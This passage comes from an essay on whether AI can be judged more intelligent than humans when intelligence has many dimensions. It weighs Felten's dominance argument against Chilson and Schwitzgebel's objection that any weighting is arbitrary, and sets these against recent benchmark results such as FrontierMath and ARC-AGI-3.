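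They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". An intelligence is more familiar the more closely it thinks or acts like us, so a dog's is more familiar than an octopus's, but that doesn't make it better. One of their examples is image recognition. Researchers can make a program misidentify a picture it had recognized correctly, often absurdly, by altering the picture in ways no person would notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that such programs respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, which counts against critics who take these errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. Optical illusions fool people in a similar way, and nobody thinks they prove that humans lack intelligence.

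Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that any set of weights is arbitrary also applies to formulas like Fourati's. They apply it even to a model that gives a low total to any system that fails badly at something important. They also doubt that anyone could draw up an unbiased list of tasks. People do badly in the deep sea and can't detect electric fields, so a list that suits us is unfair to other minds.

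### Center field, and weights with a purpose

The computer scientist Edward Felten answered Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He argued that even if intelligence has many dimensions, one mind could be more intelligent than another by being ahead on all of them. His example was playing center field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Felten wrote that every major-league center fielder is far better at it than he is, because each beats him at every skill. He could make that comparison without knowing how much throwing matters relative to running.

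This is dominance, and it refutes Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" can't mean anything. A commenter on Felten's post pointed out a weakness in this argument. We know fairly well which skills a center fielder needs, but there is no agreed list for intelligence, so a machine that leads on ten abilities might trail on an eleventh.

However, the list only needs to cover abilities that people care about, so being unable to wiggle its ears wouldn't count against a machine's intelligence. If a machine were ahead of people on every ability on the list, they could rank it above themselves without choosing any weights. They would still have to agree on which abilities matter, but that is much easier than agreeing on exactly how much each one matters.

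A machine can also rank above a person when it leads on almost every ability. Suppose it is 20 points ahead on nine abilities and 60 points behind on the tenth. With equal weights it leads by 12 points overall. The person comes out ahead only if the tenth ability counts for more than a quarter of the total, which is more than three times as much as each of the others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can always construct a model with such weights, but they also have to show that it is about as plausible as the equal-weight model. It may well be if the tenth ability is forming new memories, but probably not if it is naming smells.

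A purpose can determine how much each ability should count. GPT-5 got full marks for turning speech into text, so it would suit a company that needs recordings typed up. It scored zero for storing new memories, so on its own it would be a poor tutor for a pupil who needs last week's mistakes remembered. An economist who wants to know which jobs AI could take over might weight each task by what employers pay for it. OpenAI's definition of AGI, which Goldfeder and colleagues quote, refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". The economist can be wrong about these weights, so they are not arbitrary. But they would be a strange measure of intelligence, because a parent's unpaid work in raising a child would count for nothing.

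Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept all this, because they say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. They reject a total that is supposed to hold regardless of anyone's interests, and neither Felten's argument nor the economist's weights can produce one.

Newer models can score well on tests and still be poorly suited to a particular purpose. In *AI #197* (December 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model and accepts that it is intelligent, but he finds it a step back in many forms of usefulness and still uses Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work.

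### Where machines are ahead of people

Felten expected machines to overtake people on one dimension after another, with no single moment when they became smarter than us. The results so far fit that. OpenAI reports that Astra solves 98% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, most of which almost no adult could solve. With its memory features on, it also learned ARC Prize's games in fewer moves than the median successful player on almost every level.

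Astra did not beat the human baseline on 4% of levels, so it doesn't strictly dominate that baseline even within one test that it has nearly mastered. With the standard harness, its score of 62.7% is above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester, but this comparison is less clear because the estimate comes from the public games and Astra's score comes from the private ones.

People keep a clear lead in tasks that need a body, such as changing a nappy, which a chatbot can explain but not do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel wrote in February 2026 that AI systems still struggled with manual dexterity and couldn't reliably interpret everyday scenes. Long-term memory was the largest gap in GPT-5's profile in 2025. Astra's rise from 62.7% to 99.9% suggests that better software around a model can close some of that gap, at least for the length of a game. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a system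 can remember a colleague's preferences for a year.

The answer also depends on which people we mean. The adult Hendrycks and colleagues use as their standard has mastered everything on their list, which most graduates have not. Many real adults would lose marks for calculus or for keeping a musical beat. A machine could therefore dominate a particular person on those ten abilities long before it reached 100%, and it would still be worse than her at cooking, which is not on the list.
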